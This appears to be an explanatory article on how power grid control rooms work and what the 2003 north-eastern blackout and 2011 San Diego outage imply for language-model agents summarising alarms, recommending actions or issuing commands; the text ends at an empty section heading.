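# What Past Power Grid Failures and Attacks Imply for AI Agents in Critical Infrastructure

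## How control rooms run a power grid and where AI agents fit in

A power grid carries electricity from power plants to homes and businesses through lines, transformers and switches. Operators in control rooms watch the grid day and night and adjust it as demand, weather and equipment change. Occasionally they lose track of the grid's condition, as they did before the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada, or attackers take over their controls, as happened in Ukraine in 2015. Investigators have described such cases in detail, often minute by minute.

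Those investigations now have a second use because utilities and research laboratories are bringing AI agents towards the control room. Here, an AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps, calls software tools and may have permission to issue commands. The Harvard engineer Le Xie gave the board committee of a Texas grid operator a similar definition in *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems* (Xie, 2025), describing an agent as software that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts to complete multi-step tasks. Whether such a system would have caught the old failures, repeated them or added new ones depends a good deal on where it sits among the people and machines that already run the grid.

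### From the substation to the screen

Lines meet at substations, where transformers raise or lower the voltage and circuit breakers connect and disconnect each piece of equipment. The breakers are heavy switches that can interrupt even the current of a short circuit. Protective relays measure current and voltage and open ("trip") the breakers when the readings match a fault, usually within a fraction of a second. The relays act without input from the control room, and operators learn of the trip afterwards from an alarm.

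Operators monitor and control the grid through operational technology (OT), the computers and networks connected to physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. The main system is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers measurements and breaker positions from substations and plants every few seconds and carries commands back to them. In the control room, an energy management system (EMS) uses the SCADA data to raise alarms and run a state estimator, software that fits the noisy and partly missing measurements to a model of the network to estimate the grid's most likely current state. A contingency analysis then uses that estimate to calculate what would overload or fail if the grid lost one more element. Operators see all this on the screens of the human-machine interface (HMI) and use its controls to act, for example by opening a breaker forty miles away.

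Each layer depends on the one below. If SCADA delivers a wrong breaker position, the state estimator may produce an incorrect model of the network, and the contingency analysis will then use that model.

Contingency analysis matters because a grid can run normally and still be one failure away from an overload. Suppose two parallel lines feed a town, each rated at 100 MW and carrying 60 MW. Neither is overloaded, but if one trips, the town's whole 120 MW moves to the other, which then runs 20 percent above its rating. That line heats up and sags, and it may trip too. Engineers call a grid N-1 secure when it can lose any single element without overloads or a spreading failure, and this one is not. To make it secure, the operator has to cut the combined flow from 120 to 100 MW before either line trips, usually by running more generation on the town's side and less on the far side. Load shedding,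 which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the system, is the last resort.

For n identical parallel lines with rating R, a total flow F stays within the ratings if F ≤ nR, but the group is N-1 secure only if F ≤ (n − 1)R. With two lines, half the total capacity must stay free. In real networks, the flow from a lost line spreads over many paths. If line k carried f<sub>k</sub> and a fraction d of that flow moves to line l, the new flow on l is roughly f<sub>l</sub> + d·f<sub>k</sub>. In the town's example, d is 1, so the new flow is 60 + 60 = 120. Contingency analysis software runs a fuller version of this calculation for every line, transformer and generator on its list, and repeats it throughout the day because any change in the grid can change the results.

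### Who gives the orders

A utility's own operators control its equipment. A reliability coordinator oversees the grid across several utilities and can direct them to act, but its directions normally go to people, who do the switching. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs one such coordinator, RC West, for much of the western United States.

CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee* (2026) lists summer events that show what the job involves. On 16 June, a wildfire was causing overloads in the area of the utility NV Energy. RC West declared an insecure operating state and issued an instruction to shed load because it was worried about a cascade, a chain of disconnections in which each loss overloads or destabilises what remains. On 1 August, wildfires in the north-west again led to load shedding.

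Two other entries are less dramatic and perhaps more instructive. On 2 July RC West capped the output of SunZia, a large new wind and transmission project, at 1,064 MW because of concerns about how the contingency analysis modelled one of its automatic protection schemes. On 27 July it declared an insecure state because the calculation for certain losses between two south-western utilities did not converge, meaning the software found no solution. The coordinators treated the lack of a solution as a sign of danger. Knowing when to stop relying on the software seems to be a fair part of an operator's skill, and an AI agent doing the same job would need to know this too.

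In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki uses the psychologist Gary Klein's idea of the "recognition-primed decision" to explain how operators reach such decisions. An alarm or a contingency result reminds the operator of a similar case. The operator tests the response that case suggests in a study or simulation, then changes the generation schedule, gives an instruction or switches equipment. This works well when the situation resembles a known one and the signals are few enough to take in. Kroposki, who directs power systems research at the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US Department of Energy laboratory, gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of when operators need help.

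### Three roles for an AI agent

An AI agent can enter that sequence at different points. It can gather alarms, measurements and procedures, then summarise and interpret them for the operator. It can recommend a step for a person to carry out. Or it can issue commands that go through SCADA to the equipment with no person in between. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US industry's research body, divides control-room work in much the same way. *Control Center of the Future* (Singhvi, 2024) sets out EPRI's vision as sense-making, decision-making and action, with a human in the loop.

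The roles differ in what else has to go wrong before an AI agent's mistake does damage. A bad summary does damage only if an operator believes it, and a bad recommendation only if someone accepts it. A bad command does damage without any further error unless it is blocked by a gate, a check outside the agent that decides whether a proposed action goes ahead.

The boundaries between the roles are not sharp. An assistant that only summarises still determines which dozen of the 1,000 alarms the operator looks at first, and a tool that only recommends can leave the operator with little to do but press a key. The NLR alarm tool that Kroposki presents reports that transmission lines are overloading and offers to re-run the power flow calculation, yes or no. Next it reports that frequency is falling and offers, in the same format, to redispatch the generators under automatic control. The operator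 answers both prompts with the same key, although only the second action affects the grid, by changing the output of power plants.

Some grid equipment already acts without human approval, including relays and automatic generation control, which adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds. Engineers set those responses in advance and can test them one by one. An AI agent, however, works out its response on the spot from whatever it has read. That might help in a situation nobody planned for, but it also means that nobody has tested the response beforehand.

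### What runs in late 2026, and what is a demonstration

Much of what laboratories and vendors present as control-room AI is either not yet used in a control room or does desk work there. The best-documented deployment, at CAISO, helps with outage paperwork. Owners of lines and power plants must ask before taking equipment out of service, and CAISO's staff check how each request would affect the grid. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes a system called Genie, from the software company OATI, that picks out keywords in the requests, finds similar past outages and drafts nightly reports. In July 2025 CAISO's operators were still testing Genie's four agents one at a time. At the end of that year, CAISO's chief executive called Genie a pilot in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* (Mainzer, 2025).

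Genie has since moved beyond the pilot, according to its vendor, OATI. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, OATI senior vice president Khuhro reports that the system was live in production by July 2026 and processed more than 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, with human reviewers making the final decisions. CAISO's year-end statement covers only the pilot. Even if OATI's account is accurate, Genie mostly reads requests and makes recommendations about the next day's maintenance, which leaves people hours to find a mistake. Khuhro also describes an agent that comes closer to live operation by continuously monitoring critical outages and alerting staff to emerging problems.

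China Daily (2025) reported that after Typhoon Co-may reached China's Zhejiang province on 30 July 2025, a dispatcher at the Jiaxing branch of State Grid, the national grid company, dealt with a tripped line with help from the branch's own decision-support system, "Qihang". The newspaper calls Qihang a virtual chief dispatcher, but in its account the human dispatcher handled the fault.

The clearest public case of AI issuing commands also comes from Zhejiang. On 12 June 2026, solar output in Xinchang County rose enough to push power backwards through the local network. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that an AI dispatch agent ended the reverse flow by ordering hydropower units to stop and changing the operating mode of two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines. The case supports only limited conclusions because the system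 is a pilot, works on a county's distribution network rather than the high-voltage grid, and uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns a control policy by trial and error. Xinhua does not describe a language model that reads text and plans, and there seems to be no public account of a language-model agent with that kind of authority over a real grid.

Xinchang does not seem typical of China either. An expert told Dialogue Earth that AI in Chinese dispatch mostly assists with decisions, partly because the law has no way to assign responsibility for the tools' errors.

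The best-known American alarm assistants remain demonstrations. EPRI (2026) showed its application aLLarMa in a March webinar. Users can ask in plain English for all voltage alarms at a substation, for example, or for alarms that keep switching on and off, and the application returns a table, a network diagram and an explanation. EPRI offers it as a free public demo, labels parts of it "early stage", and names no control room that uses it. EPRI also says that guardrails eliminate hallucinations (invented statements), which is a strong claim for anything built on a language model. The additions for 2026 include "basic suggested actions", so the tool has begun to recommend actions as well as explain alarms.

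NLR, then called NREL, presented eGridGPT in 2024 as the first research effort to apply generative AI in the grid control room. It connects a language model to a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid on which the software can test a remedy before suggesting it. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows that by June 2026 the laboratory had an alarm dashboard, SEA-IT, running on its own computers with Department of Energy funding. Argonne National Laboratory, another of the department's laboratories, has built GridMind, an agent system that it describes as a reasoning co-pilot for operators.

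More AI tools for the grid are on the way. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose nearly 300 projects for its Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science and energy, according to its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, writes that the mission's funding covers tools for grid operations and real-time operator support. ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) describes one project, a tool for planning scenarios that has no part in control.

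Choi lists obstacles that help explain the gap between demonstration and use. Confidentiality agreements keep developers from getting the data they would train on. Extreme events, when help would be most useful, are the least likely to appear in training data. Utilities have to justify new hardware to the regulators who set their rates. Human operators hold a certification from NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, and it is unclear what the equivalent for an AI would be. Kroposki adds that NERC security rules currently keep cloud services out, so NLR designs for computers on the utility's own premises.

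None of these obstacles looks permanent. Kroposki's list of functions for the future control room includes automation "especially in emergency condition". The old investigations are most useful for understanding emergencies, so the third role deserves attention before anyone fills it.

### From an old incident to a claim about an AI agent

There is no record of how language-model agents behave in a real blackout, so we have to rely on indirect evidence. For each pattern of failure in the investigations, we identify the condition the harm depended on, ask whether an AI agent would create, remove or change it, and then look for relevant experiments.

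Suppose each of the two lines in the earlier town example carries 45 MW, so that the pair is N-1 secure. The data link for both lines' readings fails, and the screens keep showing 45 MW for each. Then one line trips and the other takes the full 90 MW. Over the afternoon, demand rises by 15 MW. The surviving line now carries 105 MW, which is above its rating, but the operator still sees 45 MW on both lines. The harm came from old readings that looked live, since the grid could withstand the trip and the rise in demand was ordinary.

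Whether an AI agent would have helped depends on what it could see and what it was allowed to do. If it read only those values, it would report that both lines were at 45 MW. The condition would still be there, and might be harder to notice in a fluent sentence than on a screen with a time stamp. If the agent compared time stamps, or could also see a neighbouring utility's readings, it might well remove the condition. If it had authority to issue commands, the condition would become more dangerous, because the agent could schedule extra power over the lines based on frozen numbers before anyone noticed.

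Which of these things a given agent would do is an empirical question. Xie warned in December 2025 that language-model agents tend to make mistakes when they carry out complex tasks from end to end, and that they are vulnerable to adversarial attack. Models have improved since, so experiments from 2026, in which researchers placed agents in simulated grids and control rooms, are better evidence than general warnings. These experiments can show that a failure occurs with a particular model and set of tools, but they are weak evidence of how often it would occur at a utility with trained staff and a different set-up.

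Past incidents provide limited evidence. Large blackouts with a full public investigation are rare, and only a handful of publicly confirmed cyberattacks have cut off customers' electricity. The sample is also skewed, because investigations follow serious failures. RC West counted 61 energy emergency alerts of all grades in 2024 and ten in 2026 by August, and days like those nearly always end without a blackout or an inquiry. If the software fault behind a blackout had also occurred on a hundred other days without causing harm, nobody would have written a report about those days. Investigations are therefore good evidence of how a failure can unfold, but they reveal little about how likely it is.

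Hindsight also makes past failures look easier to prevent than they were. Operators with hundreds of alarms on the screen did not know which one mattered, as investigators do now. It is easy to overestimate an AI agent for the same reason, because we imagine it noticing the signal that investigators have already identified. We also can't rerun the blackout of 14 August 2003 with an agent in the control room. A simulator can replay the electrical events, but the operators would have behaved differently with an assistant, perhaps checking more or perhaps no longer checking at all.

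Future incidents could be harder to learn from than past ones. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had computer logs and recorded telephone calls. An expert cited in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities could not work out afterwards what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why.

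## Losing track of the state of the grid

On 14 August 2003, people in several control rooms had, between them, most of the facts that could have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose lines failed first, had lost its alarms without noticing, while its neighbours and its reliability coordinator each had part of the information. Software that read everything might have combined it, which makes the blackout an attractive case for AI agents, but whether it would have done so depends on who knew what and when.

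### Perception, comprehension and projection

Operators have situational awareness when they perceive the state of the system, understand what it means and can project what comes next. Mica Endsley's *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995) treats attention and working memory as critical limits on how much operators can take in and interpret. On a grid, an operator might perceive that a line has tripped, understand that its power has moved to a neighbouring line, and project what would happen if the second line tripped too. Contingency analysis is used for this last step.

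*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, which applies the theory to 200 hospital incidents, reproduces Endsley's list of how each level fails. Perception fails when data are unavailable, hard to detect, not monitored, misread or forgotten. Comprehension fails when people have an incomplete or wrong mental model, or rely too much on default values. Projection fails when they lack a model of how events develop, or extend the current trend too far.

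### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The fullest account of operators losing track of the state of the grid is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The two governments set up the task force the day after the blackout, which cut power to an area with about 50 million people.

It was an ordinary hot afternoon with low voltages. From 13:13 a FirstEnergy operator called one power plant after another to ask for voltage support. At 13:31 Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit on Lake Erie, tripped, and Cleveland had to draw more of its power from farther away. This did not start the blackout, since investigators calculated that just before 15:05 the grid could still withstand any one of more than 800 contingencies. But FirstEnergy did not check whether it could. The company's contingency analysis had been unreliable since 1995, and staff used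 it only when they had doubts about the grid.

Then three 345-kV lines into the Cleveland area tripped within 36 minutes. Each had touched an overgrown tree while carrying no more than its emergency rating. After the first line, Harding-Chamberlin, tripped at 15:05, the system was no longer N-1 secure, because losing the Hanna-Juniper line as well would push a third line over its emergency limit. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct this, but Hanna-Juniper tripped after 26 minutes.

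More than 1,200 MVA (a measure of the total power a line carries) then shifted to other lines into Cleveland. The estimated loading of the Star-South Canton line jumped from 82 to 120 percent of its normal rating, and nine minutes later it tripped too. The lower-voltage lines around Akron, now heavily overloaded, sagged and began to trip. At 16:05:57 the relays on another 345-kV line, Sammis-Star, disconnected it because its low voltage and high current resembled a short circuit. The cascade then spread beyond Ohio within minutes.

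Three other organisations were monitoring parts of the grid: American Electric Power (AEP), a utility neighbouring FirstEnergy; MISO, FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator; and PJM, AEP's reliability coordinator.

| Time | Event | Level of awareness that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5 trips | Projection: FirstEnergy did not calculate what the next loss would do |
| 14:27 | Star-South Canton trips and recloses | Perception: FirstEnergy received no alarm and set aside AEP's report |
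| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin trips at 44% of its rating | Perception at FirstEnergy; comprehension at MISO, which received the breaker changes but did not connect them with a lost line |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper trips at 88% of its rating | Perception at FirstEnergy; projection at AEP and PJM, whose studies had not foreseen the effect of these two losses together |
| 15:41 | Star-South Canton trips for good at 93% of its emergency rating | Comprehension: FirstEnergy learned of the trip by 15:45 but still placed the main trouble elsewhere |
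| 16:05 | Sammis-Star trips | Comprehension: FirstEnergy could not confirm the overload that PJM had reported at 15:56 |

The task force sorted the causes into four groups:

- FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council did not understand how weak the Cleveland-Akron area was, especially its voltage.
- FirstEnergy did not recognise that its system was deteriorating.
- FirstEnergy did not keep trees away from its lines.
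- The reliability coordinators did not give effective diagnostic help in real time.

In its own final report of July 2004, NERC grouped the causes slightly differently and made the stronger claim that each was necessary for the blackout. By that logic, better awareness would have prevented the blackout, and so would trimming the trees a month earlier. NERC also rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, because people had decided how to test, maintain and back up the alarms. The same objection applies to any account that explains the blackout by the lack of an AI agent.

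### How MISO lost its state estimator

MISO should have provided a second check on the state of the grid. Its state estimator normally ran every five minutes, but the estimator and the contingency analysis were both still under development.

A state estimator needs a correct record of which lines are in service. It calculates the voltages x that best explain the measurements z, usually by minimising Σ (z<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>i</sub>(x))² / σ<sub>i</sub>², where h<sub>i</sub>(x) is the reading the network model predicts for meter i and σ<sub>i</sub> is the meter's expected error. In the example of the town with two identical lines and 90 MW of demand, one line has tripped, so the meters read 0 and 90. If the model still has both lines in service, the two modelled flows must be equal, so the best fit is 45 and 45, which differs from each reading by 45 MW. An error that large shows that something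 in the model is wrong but doesn't identify the mistake.

This happened to MISO twice in one afternoon. At about 12:15 its estimator returned a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. A 230-kV line in Indiana was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link between its status and the estimator. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had good results from both tools by 13:07. He had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes while he worked on the problem, and he went to lunch without remembering to switch it back on.

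Staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again because the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had tripped and its status was not linked to the estimator either. The loss of the line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy and mattered only because it disrupted MISO's calculation. At 15:09 a system engineer suggested that Stuart-Atlanta was the cause, but the MISO operator wrongly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to reach a solution on that assumption before the operator called PJM, which confirmed that the line was out. The contingency analysis solved at 15:41, the same minute FirstEnergy lost its third line.

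The task force considers the tools to have been effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04, two minutes before the Sammis-Star line tripped, although the analyst's manual runs worked during that time. According to NERC, automatic contingency analysis did not return until after the blackout.

Another MISO tool failed less visibly than the estimator because it still produced a plausible answer, though a wrong one. It monitored "flowgates", groups of lines that often limit how much power can move across a region. It took its list of outages from a shared NERC database, which some companies updated immediately and others only once a day. After Harding-Chamberlin tripped, the tool still treated the line as available and predicted no overload. According to NERC, with the correct outage it would have shown by 15:10, 22 minutes before Hanna-Juniper tripped, that losing Hanna-Juniper would overload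 another line.

### What the other control rooms knew

MISO received circuit breaker alarms from the Harding-Chamberlin trip. Clicking on an alarm did not bring up the line or flowgate involved, so an operator had to look up which line the breaker belonged to, then perhaps which flowgate the line belonged to. Nobody looked these up, and MISO found the trip that evening while going through the breaker log.

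The task force reports that MISO also had a list of several hundred contingency violations at around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's system. This seems to conflict with the timeline in the same report, where MISO had no valid solution between 13:07 and 15:41. The list may have come from a poor solution, in which case an unknown number of the violations were false.

AEP had better information about one line, Star-South Canton, because it owned the other end. At 14:32 it called FirstEnergy about the line's brief trip five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing at their end. They discussed the call among themselves at 14:51, with some concern, but did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the relays at its substation. FirstEnergy's operator answered that there had been no alarm, so there was no problem. A minute later AEP's staff decided to treat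 the relay information as a "fluke" and look for a fault in the equipment.

From 15:35 the calls came faster. Two power plants reported disturbances, and FirstEnergy's control centre in Pennsylvania asked whether something had happened near the Perry nuclear plant. Perry's operator called three times in about ten minutes and warned that the unit might not stay on line. At 15:36 MISO called to say that losing Hanna-Juniper would cause an overload, unaware that the line had tripped four minutes earlier. AEP and PJM did not know either, and were arranging relief as if the line were still in service.

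FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was fine, so they discounted each caller's report. In Endsley's terms, this was over-reliance on a default value. They suspected the local distribution network, then someone else's system. At 15:42 one of them told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick", but there is no sign that he told his colleagues at that moment. The operators kept separate handwritten logs, and the voltage operator sat across the hall from the transmission operator.

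### Arizona and southern California, 8 September 2011

Eight years later, an 11-minute disturbance cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico, including all of San Diego. FERC and NERC (2012), the US energy regulator and the standards body, investigated it together. Although no alarm program had failed this time, the operators did not know the state of the grid because of how their tools displayed results and how little they could see of one another's systems.

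The Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in the desert east of San Diego, had two transformers side by side at its Coachella Valley substation. At about 14:44, its contingency analysis showed that if one failed, the load on the other would rise to about 139 percent of its normal rating, above the 127 percent at which relays would disconnect it. The result appeared as a colour, without a sound or pop-up, on a page that operators had to call up, and the operator on duty did not have the page open.

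At 15:27 a technician at another utility, Arizona Public Service, skipped a step while isolating equipment, and a major 500-kV line tripped. Much of its power moved onto other routes, some through Imperial's network. Loading on both transformers rose to 130 percent, and within 40 seconds both had tripped. Imperial's operators saw the loading climb without knowing why, because they could see only one or two substations into neighbouring systems. Three seconds into the event they also lost accurate readings of the transformers, because the flow had exceeded the measuring scale.

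Other organizations also had an incomplete picture of the grid. Arizona Public Service had no working state estimator or contingency analysis and relied on a manual of cases studied in advance. Its operators told the regional reliability coordinator that they would have the line back within minutes, not knowing that the voltages at its two ends were too far out of phase to reconnect it. The coordinator believed them and waited. Elsewhere in the region, a federal power agency's state estimator had stopped solving by 13:59. The coordinator's tools showed violations on the agency's system, but the agency had not reported the failure, so the coordinator did not know that the agency needed to be told about them.

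### What an AI agent could have read

The case for an AI agent assumes that the facts existed, that the agent could have put them together, and that operators would have believed it and still had time to act.

The first premise holds well for FirstEnergy's own lines. Only the alarm function had stopped for good. The rest of the EMS kept collecting valid measurements for most of the afternoon and passing them to MISO and AEP. An AI agent that checked the lines every minute would have found soon after 15:05 that the Harding-Chamberlin line was carrying no power. It is less certain what the agent would have learned from FirstEnergy's contingency analysis, because the task force did not establish whether that tool's status data were up to date.

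The premise does not hold for Stuart-Atlanta. The line's owner, Dayton Power and Light, had not promptly posted the outage in the shared database, so MISO's staff did not find it when they looked there. An AI agent with the same access would have found the same gap and could easily have concluded, as the operator did, that the line was in service. A better agent would have noticed that the measured flows were inconsistent with this and asked PJM. The call took a couple of minutes, but MISO took about 50 minutes to make it. An agent with a way to contact PJM might well have saved most of that time.

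Similar gaps remain. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* cites 521 voluntarily reported events in which control rooms lost energy management system functions between October 2013 and April 2019. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) describes one failure in which two communication servers both ran as the primary and their databases no longer matched. An AI agent connected to one of them might have read grid data that was complete and orderly but out of date.

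### Whether an agent could have joined the facts

Much of the work MISO failed to do in connecting its data was clerical. It takes two table look-ups to get from a breaker to its line and from the line to its flowgate. A language model could do this, but so could ordinary software, and MISO completed its tools after the blackout. The benefit of an AI agent should be measured only by what it adds once these basic links are in place.

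At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a tree cause a fault on the Eastlake-Juniper line. The fault was actually on the nearby Hanna-Juniper line, and the report further confused FirstEnergy's operator, who could see power flowing on Eastlake-Juniper. An AI agent with a map might have reasoned that the crew had probably confused two neighbouring lines, but it might equally have checked Eastlake-Juniper, found it healthy and dismissed the report.

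Experiments give some reason to expect the second outcome. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) examined a language-model agent that searched the records of failing computer systems for the original fault. In the runs observed, the agent often did not open all the available files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. Finding one cause in scattered, uneven evidence is much the same task on a grid, although the data differ.

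*GridMind* (2025), on Argonne's agent system, describes an agent that simulates the loss of each element in turn and ranks the most critical ones from the solver's results. MISO's operators could have used such a ranking to sort through their list of several hundred violations. But the ranking would have been only as good as the solution it was based on, and a ranked list from a failed solution looks more trustworthy than an unranked one. GridMind's companion agent, which looks for the cheapest secure generation pattern, checks whether the solver converged before it interprets any results. For much of the afternoon, the most useful output at MISO would have been a statement that no valid solution existed.

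AEP and PJM needed a warning about two losses together, which is harder to produce than a warning about one. A system with 800 single contingencies has 800 × 799 / 2 = 319,600 possible pairs, so anyone searching them must choose where to look. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) gives language-model agents this kind of search with a limited number of checks. In its pilot, the agents differed in how they used their checks, whether they stopped too early and how reliably they supported their claims with evidence. An AI agent that stopped early in Ohio would have repeated AEP's mistake.

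Most grid experiments also give the agent a correct network model. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) presents GridDebugAgent, which handles failures on small test grids by acting, running a power flow and checking the result. In one example it disconnects a line, finds the voltage too high at two points, lowers the generators' settings and confirms that the violations have gone. This method is sound when the simulated grid matches the real one. If the model had wrongly shown the Stuart-Atlanta line in service, the agent could have followed every step correctly and still confirmed a fix that might not work on the real grid.

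*FLARE* (2026) comes closer to the conditions of 2003. Its agents restore power on a local distribution circuit while sensors, customers' calls and crew reports conflict. In the hardest setting, only a quarter of the measuring points report, and customers' calls and fault indicators are wrong 30 percent of the time. But FLARE leaves out the fault that affected MISO, whose flowgate tool treated an old status as current. FLARE's "stale" readings are labeled 45 minutes old, but the software generates them from the grid's present state, so an agent could ignore the label without being misled.

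### Whether operators would have believed it

FirstEnergy's operators had already heard the essential facts from people they had reason to trust. AEP had relay records from its own substation, and Perry's operator was watching his meters swing. An AI agent would have been one more source contradicting a quiet alarm screen. The premise that the operators would have acted on its warning therefore seems to be the weakest one for 2003, at least for an agent that only reported line trips.

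NERC argued that operators who knew their alarms had failed would have been more receptive to what MISO and the neighbours told them. An AI agent might have done better to first tell the operators about the alarm failure, which would have removed their reason for discounting what everyone else said.

Operators also learn how far to trust a tool by using it. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a field study of British air traffic control, found that controllers keep adjusting how much they rely on each tool as part of their daily work. FirstEnergy's staff had done this too, in a way, since they had seen alarms fail before and were not surprised when it happened. Grid operators have had little chance to do the same with AI decision support, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls "still in its infancy" in transmission control rooms. If an agent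 communicated with operators only in emergencies, they would have no record to judge it by.

Operators may believe a warning and still not act on it. Imperial's contingency analysis had predicted the transformer overload on several days in the summer of 2011, but the utility's practice was to wait for the first transformer to fail and then start generators to save the second. FERC and NERC found no indication that the operator would have acted beforehand even if he had seen the result on 8 September. An AI agent trained on the utility's procedures might have accepted the result and still recommended waiting.

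Organizations may also have different ratings for the same line. When PJM warned FirstEnergy at 15:56 that Sammis-Star was over its emergency limit, PJM, MISO and AEP had that limit as 1,076 MVA, while FirstEnergy had it as 1,310. A flow of 1,200 MVA would be 12 percent over the lower limit but 8 percent under the higher one. The owner of a line supplies its rating, so an agent that followed the rules would have used FirstEnergy's rating.

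The 2011 inquiry found a comparable error in the models. The impedance (resistance to alternating current) of the Coachella Valley transformers differed by a factor of two between the planning model and the coordinator's real-time model, which changed the transformers' calculated loading by about 16 percent. An AI agent that compared the two models could have found the discrepancy during normal operation. During the event, it would more likely have used whichever model it was connected to.

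### Whether there was time to act

In Ohio, an hour passed between the loss of Harding-Chamberlin and the loss of Sammis-Star. An agent would have had plenty of time to raise the alarm, but most of the obvious remedies would not have worked. The task force thought it unlikely that FirstEnergy could have restored the tripped lines to service, because the trees that had caused them to trip were still there. AEP requested a 350 MW cut in scheduled power trades, but such cuts usually took 30 to 60 minutes to arrange, and this one would have done little because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

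Load shedding around Cleveland and Akron was the remedy that would have worked, and the amount required grew with each line lost. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control, so an AI agent would have had to persuade people to black out part of a city while most of the lines were still within their ratings. Many of those ratings were optimistic because FirstEnergy had calculated them for a wind of 6.3 feet per second, and that afternoon the wind in parts of the Akron area was below 2. An agent comparing flows with ratings would have seen nothing wrong with Harding-Chamberlin or Hanna-Juniper in the minute before each tripped.

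An agent would have had its best chance at MISO between 15:10 and 15:32, when the grid's insecure state could be calculated and no line had yet exceeded its normal rating. MISO's authority over FirstEnergy was uncertain, because FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners. But NERC concluded that a warning in that period would have allowed MISO and FirstEnergy to take corrective action.

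The 2011 case is clearer. Imperial had 44 minutes between the contingency result and the loss of the line, enough to start generators. In the inquiry's simulation, generating 600 MW more near San Diego and 600 MW less in Arizona would have kept the transformers at 111 percent after the line tripped, below the 127 percent at which the relays act. An AI agent watching the results could have pointed out the danger in time, as could an audible alarm, which Imperial later arranged to install. Once the line tripped, the relays acted in less than 40 seconds, too little time for an operator to read an agent's explanation, check it and start a generator.

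## Alarm software that fails without anyone noticing

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's operators trusted an alarm screen that showed no warnings over telephone calls from their neighbours. The screen showed none because the alarm software had stopped, and nobody in the control room understood this for more than an hour. This was a silent failure, one that gives no sign it has happened, so people take the absence of warnings to mean that nothing is wrong.

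Other computer problems are easier to notice. *Loss of Monitoring due to a “Half Failed” High Availability Switch Pair* (Hatch, 2023) describes a utility that lost monitoring for more than 30 minutes after a pair of firewalls completed only half of a switchover. Its operators saw that their screens had frozen, and the utility moved to its backup control centre. An alarm flood is a different problem, in which the alarms work but arrive faster than anyone can read them.

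Operators who know that their alarms have failed can page through their displays by hand, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force considered possible but slow. FirstEnergy's operators had no reason to do this because they did not know their alarms had failed.

### How FirstEnergy lost its alarms

An EMS raises a status alarm when a device changes state, such as when a breaker opens, and a limit alarm when a measurement passes a set limit. FirstEnergy received its last valid alarm at 14:14. Shortly afterwards, according to the company's own analysis, the alarm process stalled on a single event and sent nothing more to the screens or the alarm log. New data piled up and overflowed the process's input buffers, which hold data waiting to be processed.

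Between 14:20 and 14:25 some of the remote terminals in FirstEnergy's substations stopped working too, and each one sent an automatic page to the IT staff. At 14:41 the main server running the alarm process failed. The system then moved all of that server's programs to a backup, as designed. But the alarm process was still stalled when it was moved, and the backup failed at 14:54.

The loss of both servers also affected other functions. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds, and automatic generation control stopped. In the control room, paper charts of line loadings kept scrolling, but the pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The task force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

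The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08. The start-up diagnostics showed that the computer and every expected process were running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm process was running but still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again, and investigators found no indication that they had told the operators about the server failures. An operator first told them at 15:42 that the alarms were not working.

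Only a "cold reboot", a full restart of the EMS, would have restored the alarms, but FirstEnergy and the manufacturer, GE, did not establish this until that night. IT staff and operators discussed a cold reboot that afternoon and decided against it, because the grid was already in a precarious state and the operators would have had even less information during the restart. A reboot at 14:20, when all three of the Cleveland lines were still in service, would have been much less risky.

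The operators did have clues. A caller reported failed remote connections at 14:19, and at 14:32 the scheduling staff mentioned that the totals on the EMS pages had not updated after they entered changes. One operator's log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, though investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. The IT staff knew that the servers had failed, and the operators knew that their screens were behaving oddly. Neither group knew enough on its own to work out that a lack of alarms did not mean the grid was fine.

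### The fault in the XA/21

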